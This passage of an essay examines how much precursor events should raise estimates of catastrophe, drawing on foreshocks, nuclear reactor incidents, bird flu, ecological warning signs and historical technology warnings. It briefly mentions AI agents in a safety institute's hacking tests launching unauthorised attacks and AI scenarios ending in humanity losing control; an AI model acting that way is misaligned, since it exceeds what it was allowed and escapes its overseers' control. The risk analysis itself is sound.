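In 2026 he dropped the first and third factors, partly because developers and officials had begun to speak openly about the danger. He kept the superforecasters' estimate but now averaged it with his own, giving 60% of the weight to their 0.88% and 40% to his 42.2%. His new inside view would have produced 3.8% under the old method, while the new method would have produced about 15.5% a year earlier. The new probabilities for the three claims therefore account for at most two of the 14 percentage points.

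The new method is no less arbitrary than the old one, as Robins says. He mentions he could have averaged on a logarithmic scale instead. With the same weights, averaging the logarithms of the odds gives 4.9%, less than a third of his headline number.

Robins had also raised his estimate before without any new event. In a recorded debate presented in Shapira's *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End*, he went from 3% to 8% just by discussing the arguments. This doesn't make 17% a bad estimate, and he may well have been right to stop discounting his own view so heavily. But a reader who saw only the headline numbers from before and after the July incidents could easily conclude that the incidents had made him five times as worried.

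### Reactions to weak and strong evidence

Ned Augenblick, Eben Lazarus and Michael Thaler, in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2025), found that people change their minds too much when evidence is weak and too little when it is strong. They found this in experiments, sports betting and financial markets. They think it happens because people usually know which way the evidence points but are unsure how strong it is, so they treat all of it as moderately strong.

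If this carries over to AI, people will overreact to most news about precursors, because a typical incident has a likelihood ratio not far from 1 for the whole catastrophe. They will also underreact to decisive evidence, such as a carefully counted experiment with a likelihood ratio in the thousands. The arguments for small and large updates could then both be right, but about different events. The comparison is loose, though, because an experimenter who draws coloured balls from a known mixture can calculate exactly how strong the evidence is, and nobody can do that for the Hugging Face break-in.

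Researchers can also look for overreaction without knowing how strong the evidence was. In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (2021), Augenblick and Matthew Rabin apply the rule about squared changes to questions that are still open. They measure uncertainty as p × (1 − p), where p is the probability a person gives. If the person is consistent, the squared changes in p should add up, on average, to the fall in uncertainty so far. If people keep raising and lowering their probabilities without becoming more certain, they are probably reacting to noise.

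Robins started at 3.38%, so the squares of all his changes until the question is settled should add up to about 0.033 on average. His jump to 17.42% alone adds 0.020, and he is now more uncertain than when he began. One person's history proves very little, because even a consistent forecaster will sometimes move a long way. The test needs many forecasts, preferably from people who answer the same question repeatedly.

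In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, panel members answered a question about AI's overall impact, rather than about catastrophe, in the first round and again in the eighth. Between the two rounds, 74% stayed within one point of their earlier answer, 15% went up by more than one point, and 11% went down by more than one point. But the share of experts who thought AI would most likely be the "technology of the century" rose from 38% to 53%, so small individual changes can add up to a clear shift in the group. A shift like this mostly concerns how powerful AI will be, and both camps in the 2023 study already expected AI to be very powerful by 2100.

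## Fields that have measured what precursors are worth

Seismologists and nuclear engineers regularly have to judge how much a precursor raises the risk, and they have enough records to attempt an estimate. In both fields, a precursor can raise the risk about a hundredfold and still leave it near 1% or below. Flu researchers and ecologists have less data, but they have found problems that also affect warnings about one-off catastrophes.

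### Small earthquakes before large ones

A foreshock is an earthquake followed by a larger one nearby, usually within days. Seismologists still debate whether foreshocks differ physically from other earthquakes, according to *Foreshocks and Their Potential Deviation from General Seismicity* (Seif, Zechar and colleagues, 2019). Nobody can recognise a foreshock at the time, so seismologists treat any small quake near a dangerous fault as a possible foreshock and ask how often a larger one follows.

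Agnew and Jones (1991), in *Prediction probabilities from foreshocks*, derived a formula for this. Let C be a large earthquake on the fault in the next three days, F a foreshock like the quake just observed, and B an ordinary quake of the same size that has nothing to do with a larger one. In simplified form:

P(C | small quake) = P(C) × P(F | C) / (P(C) × P(F | C) + P(B))

This formula is Bayes' rule, with the denominator split into the two ways a small quake can occur, as a foreshock or as an ordinary quake. It needs three inputs: the long-term probability of a large earthquake, the share of large earthquakes that have such a foreshock, and the rate of ordinary small quakes in the area.

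Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose a large earthquake has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening in any three days, and 10% of large earthquakes have a foreshock of the observed size. Ordinary quakes of that size have a 1 in 1,000 chance in any three days, so one comes about every eight years. When a small quake happens, the probability of a large one is:

0.00001 / (0.00001 + 0.001) = 1%

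The risk has risen 99-fold, and there is still a 99% chance that nothing follows.

The rate of ordinary quakes matters as much as anything known about foreshocks. If they were ten times as common, the same small quake would raise the risk only to 0.1%. In practice, aftershocks from an earlier earthquake nearby can raise that rate. Jones (1994), in *Foreshocks, aftershocks, and earthquake probabilities*, points out that these aftershocks make any one quake less likely to be a foreshock, though the earlier earthquake may also have made a large one on the main fault more likely.

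Agnew and Jones calculated how big a quake must be to imply a 1% chance of a large earthquake on the San Andreas fault within three days. The threshold was magnitude 3.6 on the Carrizo Plain and 5.3 at San Gorgonio Pass, a difference that makes the trace on a seismograph about 50 times as large. The same event can be much stronger evidence in a place where it is rare.

The foreshock rate comes from the record of moderate Californian earthquakes. Half of these had a foreshock in the preceding three days that was within three magnitude units of the main shock, so three days without such a foreshock reduce the chance of a large earthquake by only about half.

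Actual frequencies are similarly low. In *Foreshocks and time-dependent earthquake hazard assessment in southern California*, Jones (1985) reports that a main shock of magnitude 5 or more follows fewer than 1% of the region's quakes of magnitude 3 and above, and about 6.5% of those of magnitude 5 and above. The danger is greatest in the first hour and then falls roughly in inverse proportion to the time elapsed, so after ten hours it is about a tenth of what it was after one.

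Even here, experts can disagree widely about a single event. On 24 March 2009, a magnitude 4.8 earthquake struck near the southern end of the San Andreas fault. Existing methods put the chance of a magnitude 7 earthquake within three days at between 0.09% and 4%. Michael (2012), in *Fundamental questions of earthquake statistics*, traced the gap to a disagreement about how often faults produce large earthquakes. One method assumes that large earthquakes are as rare as the number of small ones would suggest, while the other assumes that some faults produce a "characteristic" large earthquake more often than that. With consistent inputs, the probability was 0.01% before the quake and rose to 0.035% under the first assumption and 1.3% under the second.

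So the precursor multiplied the risk by 3.5 or by 130, depending on which of two theories is right, and observing it gave little evidence about which one is. No magnitude 7 earthquake followed, but that was the likely result under either theory. It would take about 180 similar quakes with no large earthquake afterwards to shift the odds between the theories by a factor of ten.

Thirteen days later, an earthquake in Italy showed how badly people can handle such probabilities. Small quakes had been shaking the area around L'Aquila for months, and on 30 March one reached magnitude 4.1. A commission of experts met there the next day. A civil-protection official told a television interviewer that the small quakes were a favourable sign because they were releasing energy. On 6 April a magnitude 6.3 earthquake killed more than 300 people. In 2012 a court convicted the official and six scientists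 of manslaughter. Two years later an appeal court cleared the scientists and shortened the official's sentence.

The official was wrong, because a swarm of small quakes makes a large one more likely, not less. But an accurate statement would have sounded reassuring too. If Jones's Californian figures are a rough guide, a shock of about magnitude 4 precedes one of magnitude 5 or more at most a few times in a hundred, and precedes one as large as L'Aquila's much less often. A government that evacuated a town at every 1% warning would order about a hundred evacuations for each real disaster. Less disruptive precautions, such as spending a night or two outdoors, could still be worthwhile at 1%. Some local families traditionally did this after a strong shock.

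### Reactor faults and the hole at Davis-Besse

Since 1979, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has calculated how close incidents at American power plants came to damaging a reactor core. A review committee had called for such analyses in 1978, and the accident at Three Mile Island a year later made them more urgent. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) describes the method. Analysts start with a computer model of the plant that includes a failure probability for each important pump, valve, generator and operator action. They mark whatever failed in the incident as failed, adjust anything else the incident affected, and recalculate the probability of core damage.

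There are two versions of the calculation. If something happened that could start an accident, such as losing outside electricity, analysts calculate the probability of core damage given that event. If equipment was out of order but nothing called on it, they calculate how much the fault raised the probability over the time it lasted. The same labels apply to both:

| Label | Probability of core damage, or the increase in it |
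|---|---|
| Precursor | At least 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Important precursor | At least 1 in 10,000 |
| Significant precursor | At least 1 in 1,000 |

For events that could start an accident, the lowest threshold is higher at some plants, so that routine shutdowns don't count.

Most incidents matter very little. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) covers 165 event reports. Analysts screened out 141, examined the other 24 and found nine precursors among them, plus a tenth that had no event report. Of the 74 precursors in the ten years to 2024, two were classed as important and none as significant. Those two accounted for about 65% of the risk from all 74, so a count of incidents would be a poor measure of the danger.

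The latest significant precursor was at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 2002. During a shutdown, the owner found a pineapple-sized cavity in the reactor vessel's six-inch-thick steel head. The US Congress's auditing agency called it the industry's most serious safety issue since Three Mile Island (GAO 2004). A leak had probably lasted six to eight years, and only the thin stainless-steel lining held in the cooling water over an area of about 16.5 square inches.

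Later that year the owner found two more faults. If the vessel had burst, emergency pumps would have had to draw the spilled water from a sump and return it to the core. Loose paint and debris could have blocked the sump, and debris in the water would have wrecked the high-pressure pumps.

NRC's *Final Precursor Analysis* (2005) combines all three faults over the year before the discovery. These are the two most probable routes to core damage:

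| | Large leak | Medium leak |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the leak in a normal year | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 25,000 |
| Chance with the damaged vessel head | 2.6% | 1.5% |
| Next failure | Sump fails, 20% | High-pressure pumps fail, 100% |
| Last failure | Operators can't restore the flow, 80% | Operators don't start rapid cooling, 6% |
| Chance of the whole route | 0.42% | 0.09% |

With the smaller routes included, the total probability of core damage was 0.62%, almost a hundred times the 0.0063% for the same plant in good order. Core damage would not necessarily have released radioactivity, because the containment building was still sound.

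Together, the three faults added about 0.6% to the probability of core damage, ten times the sum of their separate contributions. With the rest of the plant working normally, the damaged vessel head added about 0.06%, and the sump and the pumps each added well under 0.001%, because an undamaged vessel so rarely leaks. In March 2002 nobody yet knew that two of the later defences were faulty, so someone assessing the cavity then would have underestimated the danger.

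One of those later probabilities had also been far too low for years. Standard plant models gave the sump a 1 in 20,000 chance of failing. By the time of the Davis-Besse analysis, newer research suggested 1 to 10% after a large leak from the vessel head, even without the extra debris. The older figure was at least 200 times lower, even though engineers could inspect the sump. It had attracted little attention because changing it barely affected the total while the vessel was assumed to be sound. NRC's analysts tested other assumptions too, and NRC (2004) gives a range from the low thousandths to the low hundredths.

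The programme's history allows a check on its probability estimates. NRC lists 57 significant precursors between 1969 and 2002, with probabilities of core damage from 0.1% to 40%. These add up to about 1.1 expected accidents. None of the 57 damaged a core, but the list excludes Three Mile Island because it did. Counting it gives one accident, which is close to the expected number. The check is rough because two events in the 1970s account for about two-thirds of the total, and NRC accepts that the simpler methods it used until 1992 may have exaggerated some risks.

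A low estimated chance of core damage from one incident can also lead analysts to overlook a problem that many plants share. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, and the NRC later put the chance of core damage at 1 in 1,000. In March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, and part of the core melted.

### Near misses

The Davis-Besse incident can be interpreted in two opposite ways. One is that disaster nearly happened, because only a thin lining not designed to hold the pressure prevented a serious leak. The other is that the defences worked, because the vessel held, the fuel casing and the containment building were unaffected, and an inspection found the damage in time.

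Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, argue that organisations learn too little from near misses because managers judge them as successes and then feel safer. In later work with Matthew Cronin, quoted in Schneier on Security's *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (2015), they found that people who see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimate the danger and make riskier decisions. Seeing it as a disaster that almost happened has the opposite effect and encourages precautions. An article from AIHA, an association of workplace-health specialists, calls the first reading "resilient" and the second "vulnerable", and adds that safety professionals are nearly alone in routinely treating near misses as warnings.

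Both readings can be partly right, because a near miss is evidence about both how often the hazard arises and how often the defences hold. Suppose a plant's managers think a certain fault occurs once in 100 years. They consider two theories equally likely: that the fault causes a disaster 1% of the time, or that only luck prevents a disaster and the fault causes one 50% of the time. This puts the overall risk of disaster at about 0.26% a year.

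Then the fault occurs and does no harm. That favours the first theory, and the chance that the next such fault causes a disaster drops from about 26% to 17%. But the managers also learn that the cause is common and that they should expect the fault every ten years, so their yearly risk rises to 1.7%, nearly seven times what it was. If they had already known how common the fault was, the harmless outcome would have lowered their estimate of the yearly risk.

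The earlier calculation for a contained step had the same structure. Near-miss research also shows that people give the good outcome too much weight, even when chance produced it. It helps to ask what stopped the disaster, because a safety system's success is evidence that it may work again, while a lucky wind direction is no evidence about next time.

### Mutations in bird flu

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that has killed about half of the nearly 1,000 people with confirmed infections since 2003, but it has never spread easily between people. In 2012 Herfst and colleagues reported that a version with a handful of mutations could pass through the air between ferrets, which catch flu in much the same way as humans. Russell and colleagues then compared those mutations with viruses found in nature. They concluded that as few as five changes to the virus's proteins might be enough, and that two were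 already common, so some natural viruses might need only three more.

The number of changes a virus has already acquired is a poor measure of how close it is to causing a pandemic, so having two of the five does not put it 40% of the way there. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the two common changes each have a 50% chance of being present and the other three each have a 1% chance, given the earlier ones. Confirming both common changes multiplies the probability of the full set by four, while confirming just one of the rare changes multiplies it by 100.

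The changes also have to occur in the same virus, so finding one mutation in one sick bird and a second in another doesn't show that any virus has both. The five changes may not be the right list either, because other combinations might work, and a virus that spreads between ferrets might still spread poorly between people. Russell and colleagues modelled how the missing changes could arise during an infection and called the threat potentially serious, but said that critical data were lacking.

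Official assessments therefore consider much more than mutations. By 2025 H5N1 had spread widely among American dairy cattle, and researchers had found signs of adaptation to mammals in viruses from several patients. In July 2025 the World Health Organization and the international agencies for food and animal health still rated the risk to the general public as low, and the risk to people exposed through their work as low to moderate. They gave these ratings mainly because they had no sign of the virus spreading from person to person.

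"Low" here describes the danger from the viruses then circulating. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention also rated the current public risk as low, but recent H5N1 viruses scored as moderate on its separate tool for assessing pandemic potential. Both ratings can be correct, because a virus that is harmless to most people today may be only a few changes from one that isn't. Neither rating is a probability, so nobody can use them to calculate how much one more mutation should raise the risk of a pandemic.

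### Warning signals that appear only in hindsight

Some lakes, fisheries and climate systems change slowly for years, then reach a tipping point and collapse. Ecologists have looked for signs that a tipping point is near. In theory, a system close to collapse recovers more slowly from small disturbances, so its measurements should vary more widely (higher variance) and each should more closely resemble the one before (higher autocorrelation). Researchers have often tested for these signals in historical collapses and found them.

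Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor’s Fallacy*, showed what is wrong with that test. They simulated an animal population that stays near a stable size but dies out if it falls below a threshold. They kept the conditions constant, so no tipping point was approaching. Even so, a run of bad luck pushed the population below the threshold in 266 of 1,000 simulations.

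They then kept only the 266 populations that collapsed, as a historian of collapses would. For each, they scored the trend in variance and autocorrelation before the collapse, from −1 for a steady fall to +1 for a steady rise. The collapsed populations showed rising signals much more often than a random sample of all the simulations. A second model, with different equations, gave the same result.

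This happens because of how the populations were selected. A population that drifts towards the threshold usually recovers, so one that crosses it must have had many unlucky shocks in quick succession. Those shocks produce a pattern that looks exactly like rising variance and autocorrelation.

Boettiger and Hastings argue that although these populations did collapse, a collapse was still unlikely at the time of the forecast, because the pull back towards the stable size was strong. A forecaster who raised the alarm at every such drift would mostly have been wrong.

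They named the mistake after the prosecutor's fallacy, which they illustrated with a California criminal case. A mathematics instructor had testified that a random person had less than a 1 in 12 million chance of matching the culprit's description. The state's supreme court overturned the conviction in 1968 because several innocent people in a city of millions might match.

A hypothetical survey of lakes shows the size of the error. Suppose 10 of 1,000 lakes will collapse in the next decade, and variance is rising in 8 of those 10 and in 198 (20%) of the other 990. Someone who studies only the collapsed lakes will report that the signal came before 80% of collapses. But only 8 of the 206 lakes with the signal will collapse. The signal has a likelihood ratio of 4, so it raises the probability of collapse from 1% to about 4%, which means about 96% of its alarms are false.

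Warning signals can also fail to appear before a collapse. In an earlier paper, *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012), Boettiger and Hastings note that variance may not rise beforehand, and that some kinds of collapse may give no warning at all. Boettiger (2012) also cites other researchers' work in which ordinary amounts of noise hid the expected signals.

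In the simulations, fitting a specific model of an approaching tipping point worked better than looking for any rise in variance, and it raised no false alarms on the 266 collapses. Boettiger and Hastings warn that the method could still raise them. A more reliable remedy is to run an experiment on many copies of the same system and count the copies that survive as well as those that collapse.

### Counting the precursors that led nowhere

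One-off catastrophe scenarios most lack counts of precursors that led to nothing. Seismologists can estimate how much a small quake raises the probability of a larger one because their instruments also record the thousands of small quakes that no larger quake follows. American nuclear plants have to report their faults whether or not anyone finds them frightening, and most of the reports lead to nothing. If people record only the AI incidents that alarmed somebody, the list will leave out cases needed for comparison, as a study of only collapsed lakes does.

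Earthquakes are the easiest case, since even large ones happen often enough to count. Core damage is too rare for that, so nuclear engineers calculate its probability from steps they can test separately, such as whether a pump survives dirty water. Parts of an AI scenario can be tested the same way. Ten of AISI's 122 attempts at one hacking challenge led to unauthorised attacks, and developers could also measure how often their monitoring catches an attack. These numbers show how often the precursor occurs and whether one defence works, but they can't show how often such an incident ends with humanity losing control. The reactor sump shows how wrong an estimate can be when a step is rarely tested.

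Harmless incidents do provide some evidence about that last question, but it builds up slowly. If every incident of a certain kind has the same unknown chance of ending in catastrophe, two harmless ones rule out only a chance above 78%, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 100 harmless incidents the upper limit is about 3%, and after 1,000 it is 0.3%. These figures assume that the thousandth incident is no more dangerous than the first. That is reasonable for small quakes on a fault that barely changes in a human lifetime, but much less so for AI systems that developers replace with stronger ones every few months.

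## Past technology warnings that rested on early signs

Nobody can count how civilisations fare after a dangerous invention, but people have often seen an early step towards a feared catastrophe and had to judge how much more likely it made the rest. Six well-known warnings of this kind had very different outcomes. Estimating how often such warnings come true would take a proper count, not a handful of famous cases. But these cases can show which later step decided the outcome and whether anyone could have known that at the time.

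### Nuclear weapons after the discovery of fission

In September 1933, the physicist Leo Szilard read that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed industrial atomic energy as moonshine. Szilard then thought of a way it might work. If an atom released two neutrons after absorbing one, those could split two more atoms, and a large enough mass of the right element would sustain a chain reaction. Szilard (1968) recalls in *Reminiscences* that he knew what this could mean because he had read H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free*, in which atomic bombs destroy the world's major cities. In 1934 he applied for a patent on the chain reaction, and he later assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret.

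Several steps were still missing. Some element had to release enough neutrons to sustain a chain reaction, the reaction had to run fast enough to explode, somebody had to produce enough of the right material, and a government had to build a bomb and use it.

Rutherford limited his remark to "the means at present at our disposal", as Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986) report in *Nuclear Fission*. He had also heard thirty years of extravagant promises. In 1903 the chemist Frederick Soddy called the earth a storehouse of explosives that might need only a detonator, and journalists wrote that an ounce of radium could drive a car round the world. In 1932 two of Rutherford's colleagues split lithium atoms with a machine, and a newspaper predicted the end of manual labour, though the machine used far more energy than the reactions released. These discoveries all looked like steps towards atomic energy,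 but none supplied a self-sustaining reaction.

Szilard's own candidates failed too, and in December 1938 he asked the Admiralty to withdraw the patent. A few weeks later he heard that uranium splits in two when it absorbs a neutron, and he cancelled the request by telegram. He had the physicist Isidor Rabi urge Enrico Fermi at Columbia University to keep quiet about a possible chain reaction. Fermi answered "Nuts!" When Rabi and Szilard asked what he meant, he said there was a remote possibility, which he put at 10%, that splitting uranium releases neutrons and that a chain reaction could follow. Rabi replied that 10% isn't remote "if it means that we may die of it".

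Fermi's 10% was for a chain reaction, so his probability for a bomb must have been lower. If he had given the later steps a one-in-five chance (an invented figure), his probability for a bomb would have been 2%. On 3 March 1939 Szilard and Walter Zinn looked for the neutrons and found them in one afternoon. If Fermi had thought the neutrons 20% likely, finding them should have raised his probability for a chain reaction to 50% and for a bomb to 10%.

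Szilard and Fermi may not have disagreed much about the numbers. Szilard recalled that both wanted to be conservative, which to Fermi meant playing down the possibility and to Szilard meant assuming the worst and taking precautions. The story rests on Szilard's memory, recorded about twenty years later. It has become popular in the debate about AI. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, from If Anyone Builds It, retells it but cautions against drawing too general a moral about remote possibilities.

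Other physicists were just as divided in 1939. Robert Oppenheimer thought he had proved that fission was impossible, but he saw the evidence a few hours later and was soon talking about bombs. George Thomson in London thought fission had an even chance of yielding a power source and a much lower chance of yielding an explosive. Henry Tizard, the British government's chief scientific adviser, didn't believe anyone could make a bomb. Szilard himself expected one kind of bomb to be too heavy for an aeroplane to carry.

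Niels Bohr had the most specific objection. He had worked out that slow neutrons split only uranium-235, which makes up 0.7% of natural uranium. In April 1939 he told colleagues that separating enough of it for a bomb would take "the entire efforts of a country".

The most important step came in the spring of 1940, when Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated that a bomb would need only a few kilograms of uranium-235, rather than tons. This deserved a stronger reaction than the discovery of fission, which had made a bomb conceivable, because it showed that one might be built during the war. In December 1942 Fermi's team ran the first controlled chain reaction, after which physicists saw little risk that a law of nature would stop them. The United States then built huge plants to separate uranium and to make plutonium, another bomb material. Bohr had correctly predicted the scale of this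 effort, but he had not expected any country to make it.

Leo Szilard helped develop the atomic bomb mainly because he feared that Germany would get it first and could then force a surrender. In an interview published by the American Institute of Physics, he recalled telling Fermi after the first controlled nuclear chain reaction in 1942 that the day would go down as "a black day in the history of mankind".

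MIRI's *New report* (2015) introduces Katja Grace's study of whether Szilard predicted and reduced the danger of the atomic bomb, as people often say. He certainly predicted it, but the people most afraid of the bomb also did much to bring it about. His campaign for secrecy failed in 1939, when Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris published its own neutron measurements. Badash and colleagues report that within about a week of another French paper that April, the German and British governments were both trying to secure uranium.

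Atomic bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki less than seven years after the discovery of fission. The world war that Wells set in 1956 in his novel has still not happened. People who feared nuclear weapons were therefore right by 1945, but the destruction of civilisation that some feared would follow has so far not occurred.

### Self-replicating nanotechnology

Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986) describes assemblers, molecular machines that could build almost anything atom by atom, including copies of themselves. Drexler calculated that if each took 1,000 seconds to copy itself, one assembler would become 68 billion in ten hours. In less than two days they would outweigh the earth, if they didn't run out of materials first. He warned that similar machines able to feed on living things could destroy the biosphere, a scenario people called grey goo.

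For the "grey goo" scenario to happen, chemists had to control individual atoms, build a general-purpose assembler, make it copy itself, and make it tough enough to survive outdoors, and then someone had to release it. In 1989, IBM researchers took a striking first step by arranging 35 xenon atoms to spell "IBM".

In the summer of 1999, a colleague told Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, that electronics made from single molecules were now practical. Joy wrote in "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", published in *Wired* in April 2000, that this news "radically changed my opinion about nanotechnology". He thought the breakthrough needed to build assemblers was quite likely within 20 years, and he urged scientists to give up the most dangerous lines of research.

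The 20 years ended without an assembler. Joy's sign was also weak, because a molecule that works as a switch shows that chemists are getting better at handling molecules but has none of the abilities that made assemblers frightening. The chemist Richard Smalley had argued that a general assembler could never work, because its "fingers" would be too big and would stick to the atoms they moved. Drexler disputed this, and no experiment has settled the argument.

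In 2004 Drexler took back part of his warning. *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, which he wrote with Chris Phoenix, argues that molecular manufacturing doesn't need machines that roam and copy themselves, and that fixed machines in a small factory would work better. A free-living replicator would be difficult to design and useless to a manufacturer, so it was unlikely to arise by accident. Phoenix and Drexler were more worried about people using the technology to make weapons.

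In the original account, each advance towards assemblers brought the world closer to an accident with grey goo. After the revision, even a working molecular factory would be a step towards grey goo only if somebody set out to make it. Nobody built such a factory, so neither account has been tested. Drexler later complained that the image of grey goo had put scientists and funders off his ideas, so the warning may be part of the reason, but a much simpler explanation is that the science needed to build the factory was missing.

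### The "cyber Pearl Harbor"

In June 1991 the security consultant Winn Schwartau told a US congressional committee that badly protected computers were "an electronic Pearl Harbor waiting to occur". In 2012 Leon Panetta, the US defence secretary, used a similar phrase for attacks that might derail trains, contaminate water supplies and shut down much of the power grid.

For a cyberattack to become a catastrophe, attackers have to want to cause one, get into important systems, and use them to cause physical damage in many places at once, faster than people can repair it. Break-ins were already common in 1991, so there was never much doubt that attackers could get in.

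Stuxnet, a program that security researchers discovered in 2010, showed that software could destroy machinery. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel. It damaged about 1,000 centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant, but its makers needed detailed knowledge of that plant. In December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers, and engineers restored it within hours, largely by operating switches manually.

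NotPetya did damage on a scale that Stuxnet had not. In June 2017 it spread from a Ukrainian accounting program to companies around the world, wiping their computers. The White House blamed the Russian military and put the damage at more than $10 billion. The attack was an economic disaster for some companies, but it didn't wreck machinery as Stuxnet had. Someone who concluded in 2017 that every step of the catastrophe scenario had happened would have been combining the physical damage of one attack with the reach of another.

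Thomas Rid argued in *Cyber War Will Not Take Place* (2012) that no cyberattack had yet amounted to an act of war, because none had been violent, political and a means to an end. States that could attempt a much larger attack have reasons to hold back, since they fear retaliation and often gain more by spying. Criminals and terrorists may be less cautious but have usually lacked the skill.

On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap AI models. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have stopped nearly all of them.

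This rise is worrying, even though each attack is ordinary, if a lack of skill has been the main thing preventing a catastrophe. It matters less if the main thing has been fear of retaliation, because cheap AI doesn't make a government any safer from reprisals. After 35 years, Schwartau's warning has not come true, but it hasn't clearly failed either, because he gave no date or threshold of damage.

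### When people act on a warning

Governments and scientists responded to the other three warnings on a large scale, so what happened next is weaker evidence about whether the warnings were right. Suppose a warning has a 50% chance of being right. If it is right and nobody acts, disaster follows 90% of the time, and if it is wrong, disaster never follows. When nobody acts and nothing happens, the probability that the warning was right drops to 9%. But if acting on a correct warning cuts the chance of disaster to 10%, then when people act and nothing happens, the probability that the warning was right drops only to 47%.

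A critic who treats the lack of a disaster as proof of a false alarm is therefore using the wrong calculation. Defenders can make the opposite mistake, because anyone whose false alarm led to an expensive response can say afterwards that the response worked. To settle the matter, people need other evidence, which they can get by measuring the danger directly, finding out what happened where nobody took precautions, or relaxing the precautions gradually and observing the results.

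### CFCs and the ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. Rowland (1995), in *Nobel Lecture in Chemistry*, explains that nothing in the lower atmosphere removes CFCs, so they last for decades. Some drift up to 25 or 30 kilometres, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. A chlorine atom destroys an ozone molecule, then a second reaction frees the chlorine to repeat the cycle, about 100,000 times. Industry was releasing about a million tons of CFCs a year.

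Part of this was confirmed quickly. In 1975 two research groups collected air from the stratosphere with balloons and found CFCs in almost exactly the amounts that Rowland and Molina had calculated for each height. The gases did rise, and sunlight did break them up. That left the question of how much ozone would disappear, and the US National Academy of Sciences kept changing its estimate:

| Date of estimate | Eventual loss of ozone |
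|---|---|
| 1976 | About 7%, with a range of 2–20% |
| Reported in February 1980 | 16.5% |
| 1982 | 5–9% |
| 1984 | 2–4% |

The 1976 estimate is from Resources for the Future. The next is from *New assessments of ozone depletion* (Jacobs, 1980), which also mentions a British government report expressing doubt that such estimates meant much. The last two are from *Ozone less endangered*, a March 1984 editorial in The Christian Science Monitor.

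Governments had responded only partly. According to NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*, the Academy supported Rowland and Molina's theory in 1976 but advised the government to postpone regulation. A month later, American agencies proposed phasing out CFCs in spray cans. Canada, Sweden and Norway also restricted them, but most countries did not. Anyone who followed the official estimates up to 1984 would have had good reason to think the danger was shrinking.

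In May 1985 Joseph Farman and colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that average October ozone over their station at Halley Bay had fallen from 300 to 320 Dobson units (the standard measure of ozone overhead) in the 1960s to below 200 in 1984. Rowland calls this the greatest surprise of the whole story. A Japanese station had measured about 200 units in October 1982, but scientists recognised the significance of that measurement only a year after it was first reported, according to a timeline from WMO, the UN's weather agency.

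The models did not include a second kind of chemistry. In the Antarctic winter, the lower stratosphere gets cold enough for clouds to form. Reactions on the cloud particles turn harmless chlorine compounds into forms that spring sunlight breaks apart. The freed chlorine then destroys ozone through a different cycle from the one Rowland and Molina had described. Their scenario was right about the cause and the harm, but it did not include the process that caused the worst damage.

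Some scientists suspected a natural change in winds or chemistry instead. On 23 August 1987, a research aircraft found high levels of chlorine monoxide, a product of ozone destruction, in the air over Antarctica while ozone was still nearly normal. By 16 September, about two-thirds of the ozone there was gone, and along the ragged edge of the affected air, ozone was low wherever chlorine monoxide was high. A change in the winds could explain low ozone but would be very unlikely to produce that match.

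On the day of the second flight, before the cause was certain, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, an agreement to halve CFC production by the end of the century. In 1990 and 1992 they replaced the cut with a complete phase-out, due by 1996 in the main industrial countries.

People averted most of the danger, but there is little doubt that it was real, because some of the damage happened and researchers measured its cause. The Nobel Prize's *Press release* says that Molina and Rowland had underestimated the risk. The Academy's 1976 report projected a 3.5% loss of ozone after 50 years if CFC releases stayed at their 1973 rate. By 1995 the loss over the northern temperate zone was already close to 10% in winter and spring and 5% in the rest of the year, although particles from a 1991 volcanic eruption had probably added to it.

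The ozone hole still forms every year, and its size depends on the weather as well as on chlorine. WMO (2026) ranks the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. NOAA (2026) reports that the 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring because the winds that trap cold air over Antarctica were unusually strong. It would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-destroying chemicals had still been at their 2000 peak. Someone who judged the treaty by a single year's hole would have reached opposite conclusions in 2025 and 2026.

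### Recombinant DNA and Asilomar

In 1971 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg was planning to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in hamsters. Other scientists worried that the altered bacteria might infect laboratory workers and spread cancer, and Berg postponed the experiment.

For that to happen, bacteria had to accept and copy foreign DNA, the DNA had to make them dangerous, and they had to escape, survive in people and spread. By 1974 researchers had shown that the first step was easy. Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their colleagues had put toad DNA into bacteria by a method that many laboratories could use.

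In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to put off certain experiments, including those with genes from tumour viruses. They acknowledged that their concern was based on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". The following February about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California. They recommended that most of the work go ahead under precautions matched to the likely danger, including using weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside a laboratory. The US National Institutes of Health issued similar rules in 1976.

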